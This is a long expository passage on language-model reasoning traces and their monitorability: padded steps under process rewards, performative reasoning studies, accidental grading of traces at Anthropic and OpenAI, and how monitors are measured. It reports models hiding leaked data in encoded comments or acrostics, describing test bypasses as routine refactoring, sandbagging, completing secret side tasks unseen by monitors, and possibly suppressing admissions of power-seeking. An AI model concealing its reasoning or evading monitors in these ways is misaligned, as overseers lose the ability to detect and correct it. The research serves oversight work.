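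Cheng and colleagues' experiment separates the two causes even more clearly. With the same grader, model and problems, scoring each solution by its weakest step instead of the sum of its steps delayed the collapse from training step 25 to step 270. The sum was therefore responsible for the early collapse, but it cannot explain the later "Thank you." answers. Those suggest a fault in the grader, which had learned to recognise errors and so did not penalise an empty pleasantry that contained none. The grader also failed on the appended matrix problem, where it gave full marks to a correct solution of the wrong problem.

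The repetition that Zhang and colleagues saw probably needed both a grader that failed to mark down repeated lines and a formula that gave reward for each line. The grader's failure would do little harm if repetition added no reward, and the formula would do less harm if repeated lines got low scores. Their repair changed both the grader's training and the meaning of the reward, so the results don't show which change helped more. One could find out by using their new grader with the old formula.

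Better formulas are easy to write once someone has noticed the problem, but better graders may take longer because most labels record only whether a step is right, not whether the solution needed it. Cheng and colleagues' grader scored 57.5 on a standard test of finding the first wrong step, slightly above the previous best for an open process reward model. On another test, it scored 70.2 for judging whether steps were sound but only 52.2 for simplicity, which covers redundant and circular reasoning. Neither test measures whether the model that wrote a solution used the steps to reach its answer.

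## Reasoning that continues after a model has settled on its answer

To find out whether a model needed the steps it wrote, researchers have to know when it settled on its answer. A pupil who knows that seven eights are 56 can still add up the eights one at a time, and her page looks the same either way. A language model is easier to examine because researchers can stop it partway through its reasoning and ask for an answer, or read its internal activity as it writes. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that models often keep reasoning well after their answer has stopped changing.

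These traces are a useful comparison for the padded solutions that other models wrote to earn step scores, because nobody had rewarded these models for reasoning at length. DeepSeek scored some of R1's reasoning for language and harmlessness, but neither score rewarded extra steps.

### Finding the moment of decision

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on four-option multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways of predicting early which answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong.

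One was a probe, a small program trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. This probe estimated the chance that the model would finish with A, B, C or D, using one layer's activity over all the text so far and learning which words to weight most. Averaged over all points in R1's responses to recall questions, the best probe predicted the eventual answer correctly 88% of the time. A simpler probe that used one word at a time was correct 32% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

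A probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training another probe on random answers. It did no better than chance, but it would have failed whether or not the original probe was working out answers itself. The similar pattern from forced answering is more reassuring, because that method involves no trained probe. The researcher cuts off the trace, adds an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening of an answer, and records how likely the model is to write each answer letter. This puts the model in an unfamiliar position, which the smaller models handled badly.

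The remaining method used only the text. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the trace so far, then either named the answer the model was heading for or replied that it was too early to tell. It was instructed not to solve the question itself and to treat a review of the options as neutral.

If the probe can find the model's eventual answer at a point where the monitor can't, the answer is not yet apparent in the text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Their definition covers more than cases like that of Roselyn, who wrote her separate draft to appease a teacher, because it doesn't require that the text be meant to satisfy a reader.

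### Recall questions and hard science

The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

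To express this as a number, Boppana and colleagues divided the traces into twentieths, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and compared how steeply the curves rose:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|, averaged over the trace

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% over a trace, and the monitor's from 40% to 100%. Counting the whole trace as one unit, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, and performativity is the difference, 0.4. If both rise from 30% to 100%, performativity is 0. Using the probe, R1's performativity was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. Using forced answers instead, it was 0.505 and 0.010. GPT-OSS showed a smaller gap between the two sets of questions, with probe figures of 0.435 and 0.227.

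Performativity compares the slopes of the probe and the monitor, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. A score of 0.417 therefore does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was unnecessary. The score also depends on how cautious the monitor is, and this one was instructed to answer "N/A" when in doubt. A less cautious monitor would probably have named more answers early, which would have reduced the gap.

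Some steps can be unnecessary even when the performativity score is low. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on the science questions as soon as the probe was 80% confident and used the probe's answers, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved half of the text. On the recall questions, stopping at 95% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the text. A model can state its answer in the trace as soon as it reaches one and then go on checking, and the score would not register the checks.

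One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident of R1's answer before the reasoning began, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 considered the differences between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Stopping R1 at 90% would have kept the wrong answer. Some reasoning that looks unnecessary may therefore be useful because it occasionally corrects an error, even if it usually changes nothing.

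On the recall questions, the probe could also read the eventual answer much earlier in the full R1's reasoning than in that of smaller models trained to imitate it. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall.

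### Changes of mind

Models often interrupt their reasoning with "wait" or "let me reconsider". Writing this when the answer was never in doubt would be performative in a stronger sense than going through the options again. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark each step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation, then separated out the 215 of 522 recall responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout.

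In responses where the probe detected no serious doubt, R1 changed course about 2.0 times per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 times in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. The researchers conclude that these changes track genuine uncertainty. The figures support a link, but the abstract's claim that the changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief is too strong, because R1 still made them nearly half as often when the probe detected no serious doubt.

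It is less clear whether the text changes course when the model's answer shifts. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, then checked whether the text changed course within ten steps. On R1's recall questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a jump as at other times. The pattern did not hold on the science questions, the results for GPT-OSS were mixed, and the trends changed substantially when the ten-step window was made a different size. A trace with a lot of backtracking probably comes from a model that was unsure, but the word "wait" does not reliably mark when its answer shifted.

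### Agreement between the network and the text

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning questions. They used the logit lens, which converts activity inside the network into word probabilities, as if the network were about to write its next word. They counted a model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3 at the end of a step, and they counted the text as having reached the answer once it appeared anywhere in the text.

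The agreement score is the share of steps on which these two verdicts match. Suppose a model writes ten steps, commits to the answer at step 3 and states it at step 8. The verdicts match on steps 1 and 2, when the model has neither committed to the answer nor stated it, and on steps 8 to 10, when it has done both, so agreement is 50%. The score averaged 61.9% across the nine models and seven question sets.

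Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was what they call a confabulated step, which the model writes after its answer has stabilised and which hardly changes the answer's probability. In one trace, a model was 97% committed to the right answer after its first step, then used ten more steps to calculate the average speeds of five runners. Every calculation was correct, but none changed the answer's probability by more than three percentage points.

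Li and colleagues' rule for this type is looser than the description. It requires only that the two verdicts disagree and that the probability barely moves, so it would also include a step where the text already contains the answer and the probability stays near zero. Gemma 3 27B's probabilities are so compressed that all 5,880 of its mismatches fell into this category, though excluding this model lowers the category's overall share only to 56.5%. Li and colleagues also checked 1,704 confabulated steps and found an average probability of 0.85 for the answer, which is reassuring for that sample. They stress that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but they had selected steps on which its probability hardly moved.

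Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a different method to find when a model settles on its answer, and saw a similar pattern. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, they measured the probability of the answer at the end of each reasoning step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from passing guesses to a stable, high probability, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

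*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks the model's predicted answer through the trace and measures how often it switches and how much text follows the decision. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) looks for the point where the model's preference among a fixed set of answers stabilizes, and leaves open whether the written reasons are faithful. Researchers who use such definitions can identify the last switch only from the complete trace, which the model did not have while it was writing.

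### Are the later steps load-bearing?

A stable probability suggests that a step did nothing, but changing the step is a better test. Li and colleagues took 1,733 traces with confabulated steps, replaced one such step in each with text of the same length from another trace, left the rest in place, and had the model answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby step or a random one in the same trace lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

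The confabulated steps therefore mattered less than the others, as the researchers expected. But a 2-point loss is also small, so corrupting any single step usually made little difference. The models may have recovered the missing information from other steps that repeated it. Corrupting all the later steps together would be a harder test of whether the model needed any of them. On one set of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA, corrupting a single confabulated step led to a loss of 8.8 points, so the models needed at least some of the supposedly idle steps there.

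The researchers also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut at a confabulated step than at a random step. However, they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, while a random cut could come before the model had worked anything out. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points. It appeared mainly on puzzles and knowledge questions with simple answers, and not on mathematics problems or GPQA-Diamond. A comparison with the complete trace would show more directly what the remaining steps contributed.

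### Why the papers seem to disagree

Boppana and colleagues find more genuine reasoning on harder questions. Li and colleagues find that agreement between the network and the text tends to be lowest where writing a trace improves accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and question set. These findings seem to conflict, because a trace would probably help most with hard questions.

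The two papers don't conflict on GPQA-Diamond, the one question set they both used. Agreement there was between 70% and 81% for all nine models, well above the overall average. The negative correlation comes almost entirely from another set, ProsQA, which requires the model to follow links between invented categories. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

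On ProsQA, the models almost never found the answer without a trace, but were right more than 94% of the time with one. Agreement was between 4% and 37%. A model could follow the links in its first few lines, settle on the answer, and then spend 30 steps checking the path. Its trace would be extremely useful even though most of it was unnecessary. This difference between difficulty and usefulness accounts for part of the tension.

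The papers also measure different things:

| | Boppana and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer they look for | The model's eventual answer | The correct answer |
| Sign of it in the network | A trained probe or a forced answer | The probability of the answer word |
| Sign of it in the text | The model leans towards it | The answer has appeared |
| Summary figure | Difference between two slopes | Share of steps that match |

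The third row matters most for multiple-choice questions. A trace that begins by repeating the options may already contain the correct answer, so the text counts as having reached it before the model has chosen. Boppana's monitor had instructions to ignore this repetition. A similar effect may explain the strange results on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, where agreement was around 90% for four models and no higher than 25% for the other five. Agreement for Qwen2.5 was 90% with 7 billion parameters, 19% with 14 billion and 90% with 32 billion. Differences in how the models word their answers seem a more likely cause than differences in how they reason.

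The logit lens can also lag behind the reasoning. In one of Li's examples, a model proved the minimum value of an expression in one step, but the probability of the answer was still 0. It rose to 1 in the next step, where the model stated the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect commitment to an answer word rather than knowledge of the solution.

These differences and the influence of ProsQA are enough to explain the apparent disagreement, even if both groups are right about their own data. Neither paper tests this explanation, which would require applying both measures to the same traces.

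### What an outcome reward leaves behind

Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, an outcome reward makes every word in a successful attempt more likely, including words that had nothing to do with the success. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are correct, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The phrase "let me consider each option" appears in six correct attempts and four wrong ones. Training reinforces the phrase in the six and discourages it in the four, so it becomes more likely on balance, although it may not have helped.

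Luck of this kind evens out over many questions, but a phrase that regularly accompanies good answers for some other reason keeps becoming more likely. For instance, the model may tend to write it when it has understood the question. Later the model may learn to answer such questions without the phrase. But once all 16 attempts are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the outcome reward no longer makes the phrase more or less likely, and it stays in the trace. A length penalty could remove it, but would also grade the trace.

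*Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, offers some evidence that reasoning traces change depending on what happened to coincide with reward during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, was trained to recommend whether to approve loans. It was rewarded for correct recommendations and for using the required format, but not for the content of its reasoning. In one version, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. After training, the model followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases and never gave nationality as a reason.

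The reasoning traces gave other reasons. One described the deficit of a 65-year-old Canadian who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned as a minor concern, while another described a relatively high risk of default for an American with the same age, job and finances.

The researchers repeated the training with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and income. After training, the model used the relevant attribute in its reasoning somewhat more if doing so had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and less if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. This is consistent with outcome rewards strengthening whatever text appears alongside success. The shifts were modest, though, and the researchers relied on another language model to judge whether each trace really used an attribute. The training settings also appear to include a common penalty for drifting from the original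 model, which would apply to the reasoning too and might have prevented larger changes.

Another test complicates the idea that these traces had no effect on the answer. The researchers took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the question and had the trained model decide again with the old trace in place. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The model mostly followed the written argument, even though nationality had shaped that argument. A trace can therefore affect a decision without faithfully reporting the reasons for it. The result doesn't show that the model needed a trace, because it might have made the same decisions based on nationality without writing one.

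### From graded answers to ungraded reasoning

Developers sometimes penalise a model for what appears in its answers but not for what appears in its reasoning trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes two ways the penalty can still affect the trace. First, the same network produces both the reasoning and the answers, so learning to write good-looking answers can carry over to the reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces that reasoning.

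Suppose half of a model's traces mention a flaw in a test and half don't. The grader sees only the answers, and approves 60% of answers whose traces mention the flaw and 90% of the rest. Traces that don't mention the flaw then earn above-average rewards, so training makes them more common, though the model may still be using the flaw.

The evidence comes mainly from small experiments. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an earlier research note on the same effect, reports that in toy environments, penalising a property of the answer was enough to suppress that property in the trace, even when it was relevant to the task. The researchers later developed a countermeasure for each of the two routes. Their summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that these made the traces easier to monitor in two of three settings, with task performance as good or better.

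The partial success of the countermeasures is some evidence that the two routes they target are real, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in the training of a large commercial model. Monitorability changed little overall in OpenAI's two large training runs, so the effect may be weak there, or other effects of training may offset it. A company policy against grading traces removes the most direct pressure on them, but pressure on the answers can still affect the traces.

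### Surplus that no reward produced

Unnecessary steps can also come from imitation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models (124 million parameters) to imitate worked solutions to artificial arithmetic problems, without using rewards. Each problem came with a record of which quantities a solution needed, so a program could check every step. When the training solutions contained valid but unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps too.

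When a problem is easy enough, a model can write irrelevant working and still get the answer right. Some models trained on solutions to different problems answered about 82% of questions correctly at the difficulty levels they had trained on, although none of their traces was a valid solution. Most of that success came from short problems. On the longest problems in that range, they got only about 20% right, not much better than the 15% a model would get by always answering zero.

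These models are far smaller than any commercial system, but larger ones also learn by imitation. Li's study included three models that learned to reason from R1's traces, and compared each with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size and design. At 7 billion parameters, average agreement between the network and the text was almost the same in both. It was about 6 points higher in the R1 imitator at 14 billion, and about 11 points lower at 32 billion, mostly because of the erratic MMLU-Pro results. The ordinary models also wrote many confabulated steps, so training on R1's long traces can't be the only source of them.

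Surplus reasoning in a trace is therefore not evidence that a grader rewarded it. The step-scoring experiments are better evidence, because the number of steps changed with the reward formula. For a single model, there is usually no such comparison. In 41% of R1's responses to recall questions, the probe predicted the answer with high confidence throughout. If a developer rewarded R1 for thorough reasoning and the figure rose to 45%, the reward could have added only about 4 points. Even those might come from the additional training, so the developer would also need a copy of R1 given the same training without that reward.

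## Reasoning traces graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

To compare a model with a copy trained without a particular reward, a developer must know which rewards depended on the reasoning trace. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some graders had received reasoning traces during training, though both companies had meant to keep traces from graders.

### Why developers keep traces from graders

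Models often write down what they are doing wrong. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to a model's traces, actions and answers was very good at catching attempts to get around programming tests. Using such a monitor as a grader that lowers the reward for every bad plan it finds is risky, because researchers have found that penalising stated bad intentions can remove the statements and leave the misconduct in place.

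OpenAI describes the reasoning trace as a private space, like human thought, where a model can consider anything without punishment. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* refers to an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its leading models, which rules out rewards based on what a trace contains. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's aim as avoiding strong pressure, which is a looser promise. A grader that occasionally reacts to a trace would break the first commitment but perhaps not the second.

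Anthropic also avoids training against its monitors. It compares them to a test set, the examples that researchers hold back from training so they can check what a model has learned. But it relies on traces less than OpenAI does. In its risk assessment, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely and accurately, and cites studies in which models left out unflattering information.

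### Anthropic's exposed episodes

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026), which assesses the risks of the model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses that a technical error let reward code see the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

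The 8% is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error let the trace affect the reward, because reward code with access to a trace doesn't necessarily use it. A program that compares the final answer with a known solution gives the same reward whatever the trace contains. But some of the exposed traces went to preference models, which learn to predict which responses people would prefer, and how the reasoning reads could easily affect their scores.

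Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, and its test results are mixed. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to do its main job while completing a secret side task that a monitor must not notice. In attempts with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its traces contain. In another test, an investigator tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation, and Mythos Preview kept the secret less well than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, which could explain the SHADE-Arena result even if the error had no effect.

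Anthropic had better evidence that the model was not using a private code. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, so the exact wording was not carrying hidden information. This test cannot detect omissions, though, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

These traces were under another pressure besides the error. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could inherit that habit even if its traces were never graded.

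Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought). A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces to graders, fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the traces of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this.

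Redwood argues that somebody could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs contain a trace that should not be there, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so the same check would probably have missed the smaller error.

A developer can also change only the trace in a finished episode and run the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than it normally varies between runs, the trace is affecting it. The same test can be used on a model to check whether its answer depends on a particular reasoning step. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most such errors would take one person a couple of weeks, but this relies on guesses about how Anthropic organises its training.

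### How researchers measure monitorability

A developer that finds exposed traces knows that training may have changed them. To test whether the traces became less useful to a monitor, OpenAI could use 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that it had introduced in December 2025. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then check the monitor's answer against what happened.

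In some of the evaluations, researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether it influenced the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a physics question that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming problem.

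The main score, called g-mean², rewards a monitor for catching real cases and for leaving the others alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes it as a simple product:

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

| Monitor's behaviour | Real cases caught | Other cases cleared | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads traces well | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
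| Rarely raises an alarm | 30% | 99% | 0.30 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A monitor cannot do well on this score by flagging almost everything or almost nothing. But the score depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a weak monitor can make an informative trace look useless.

In evaluations with hints, a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint, so researchers run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer 21 times with the hint (70%) and 12 times without it (40%), the estimated effect is 30 percentage points. A difference of one or two answers could easily be chance, and counting it as an effect would penalise the monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist.

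During a long training run at OpenAI, the company's monitor seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging, and that the score calculation was counting ordinary mistakes as deliberate. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass, they report no score.

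A trace can score well without being complete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. The trace is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow the calculation. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability instead of faithfulness, which it considers too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

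Each evaluation covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that many properties remain untested. A constant score is therefore good evidence about behaviour that appears in the evaluations, but weaker evidence about rare behaviour that they are unlikely to produce.

### OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.4

OpenAI found its mistake after building a system that automatically detects when training rewards depend on traces. Staff scanned earlier training runs with it and found that some language-model graders had seen the traces of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, which are complete records of the model's attempts.

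The company sent a draft of its account to Redwood Research, which had earlier praised the company for apparently avoiding this mistake. The resulting review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, describes two main lines of evidence that the grading did little harm.

First, OpenAI compared graders that were given the trace with graders that weren't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders without the trace whose instructions differed slightly, so any influence of the trace was too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between graders.

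Second, monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model depends more on how the score changed during a single run.

Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, since a large effect would probably have shown up in at least one of the tests. OpenAI also described experiments in which it deliberately graded traces and looked for changes in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than any of the affected models had, and none of the amounts of training tested changed the properties the researchers measured. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties but warns that others may change more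 quickly.

### A rare penalty on rare admissions

A grader could give nearly every trajectory the right score and still discourage one important kind of statement. Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores, and that the grader lowers the reward in exactly those cases. The penalised share of all trajectories would be:

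1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 in 100,000

Among a million trajectories, the affected grader would score 15,000 and penalise 15 of them. Redwood gives this rate as 1.5e-4, or 150 in a million, which is ten times too high. That figure is correct for a different example in its footnotes, in which the trace affects the grader's score 1% of the time.

Both of OpenAI's main tests could fail to detect such a penalty. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases, so nobody would notice an additional 0.1%. The monitorability score could also stay the same, because the model would stop mentioning its goal but otherwise reason as before.

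It is harder to say whether so few penalties would teach the model to stay silent. Redwood worries because commercial training runs are enormous. It guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. In the example from the footnotes, the trace would then affect the scores of up to 1.5 billion tokens. The corrected share for the rare admissions gives 150 million. That is still a lot of text, so the mistake does not refute the objection, but the training pressure is ten times weaker than the printed figure implies.

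Another reason to doubt the example is that OpenAI's staff and monitoring models could have noticed the habit before it disappeared. If the model also mentioned its goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that other graders scored, the same million would contain about 985 more admissions for them to find. Redwood similarly says that OpenAI may have read enough traces to know that this did not happen. OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Subtler statements, or admissions that appeared only in the affected tasks, would be easier to miss.

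Redwood agrees with most of OpenAI's analysis and says the investigation removed 80% of the concern about deploying the models that the disclosure would otherwise have added. It puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying things at about 3%, with a question mark after the number.

Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about the action to carry it out. The greater loss would be early warning of bad goals. Like a trainer reading a portfolio that leaves out a doctor's mistakes, researchers could take the absence of such goals from the traces as evidence that the model had none. They might then use its outputs to train the next model.

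Readers who trust OpenAI will find this evidence more reassuring than those who don't. Redwood says that OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by editing the post before publication. But OpenAI kept the amount of reinforcement learning confidential, and Redwood calls the post "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumes that the company would report only favourable evidence.

Redwood Research also thinks that accidental grading may not be the main threat to traces. Developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, and the effects of grading answers can spread to ungraded reasoning. Either could matter more than the small share of GPT-5.4's training in which a grader saw the trace. In Redwood's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do, but he does not think the accidents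 are the main reason. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, so rewards for good answers also shape the reasoning.

### Astra's shorter traces

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a much clearer decline in monitorability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the new model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its traces and better able to control what they contain.

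OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for three kinds of monitor. A monitor that saw only the traces and one that saw both traces and actions did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra, though not always for encouraging reasons. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them in encoded comments that were easy to spot, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

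Most of the gap came from traces that were very short or empty. Monitors generally do better with longer traces, which give them more evidence, so researchers compare the models at similar lengths. The gap largely closed in several environments once Astra wrote as much as its predecessor, but it remained in two. One of these tested whether a patient's opinion influenced the model's answer to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that seemed independent of the patient.

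When Astra got around a constraint in an impossible programming task, it often described the workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a bypass. A monitor's uncertainty about where to draw the line explained much of the difference. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but such wording still makes cheating harder to find.

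Researchers measure a model's control over its traces by giving it instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. When OpenAI tested 13 models, none followed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI later reported success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

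One instruction told the models to think about anything except the question, which asked for the name of an official known as the masked man on the white horse. In its reasoning trace, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and then it answered correctly. The trace was a performance for whoever gave the instruction and had no apparent role in finding the answer. A model that could do this on a hard problem would be much more worrying, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text.

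Greater control does not always mean lower monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models, using six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the evaluation. A model's control over capital letters may be a poor predictor of whether it can hide cheating.

### Possible causes of the decline

There is no direct evidence connecting Astra's traces to the accident with GPT-5.4. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading pressure acted on Astra's traces. This is the company's own judgement, and it does not rule out indirect pressure from rewards on answers or imitation of older models. OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had so much control over its traces. It had found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas in an earlier experiment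 with a small open model, control had fallen by more than a factor of ten.

The most informative clue may be OpenAI's finding that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage without a trace may have grown about tenfold. A model that needs less written reasoning can write shorter traces without being rewarded for doing so. OpenAI found that the increase in control was correlated with this ability, but the correlation does not show whether one caused the other or a third change caused both.

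Another proposed cause was the network's design. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra used recurrent depth, which passes information through some of the network's layers repeatedly. This would let a model do more sequential work before writing anything, so less of its reasoning would have to appear in the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the original report for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of the design. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the difference in control. That does not settle whether the design contributed to the shorter traces.

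OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it behaved better. In simulations of 54,218 internal programming tasks, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline in monitorability may explain part of this difference, because a monitor may miss more misbehaviour when a model is harder to read. Missed cases probably do not explain all of it, since many serious cases, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in the model's actions. Checking a sample of unflagged tasks by hand would still be more convincing than the count of flags.

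### Outside checks on training

After the accidents, OpenAI proposed stricter requirements for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a leading model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. To cover accidental grading, the document could include a scan for exposed traces and the results of tests of whether changing the traces changes the rewards.

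OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. OpenAI can therefore stop a run when the score falls, instead of discovering the decline in a finished model. In Astra's system card, OpenAI had said that it would not accept further degradation beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models were aligned, but the card did not give the limit.

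Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. It will have access to relevant training data, intermediate versions of the models and records of changes to their training.

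Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The amount of reinforcement learning could be withheld, because OpenAI treated that number as commercially sensitive when Redwood needed it to judge how much a rare penalty could have changed GPT-5.4's traces.

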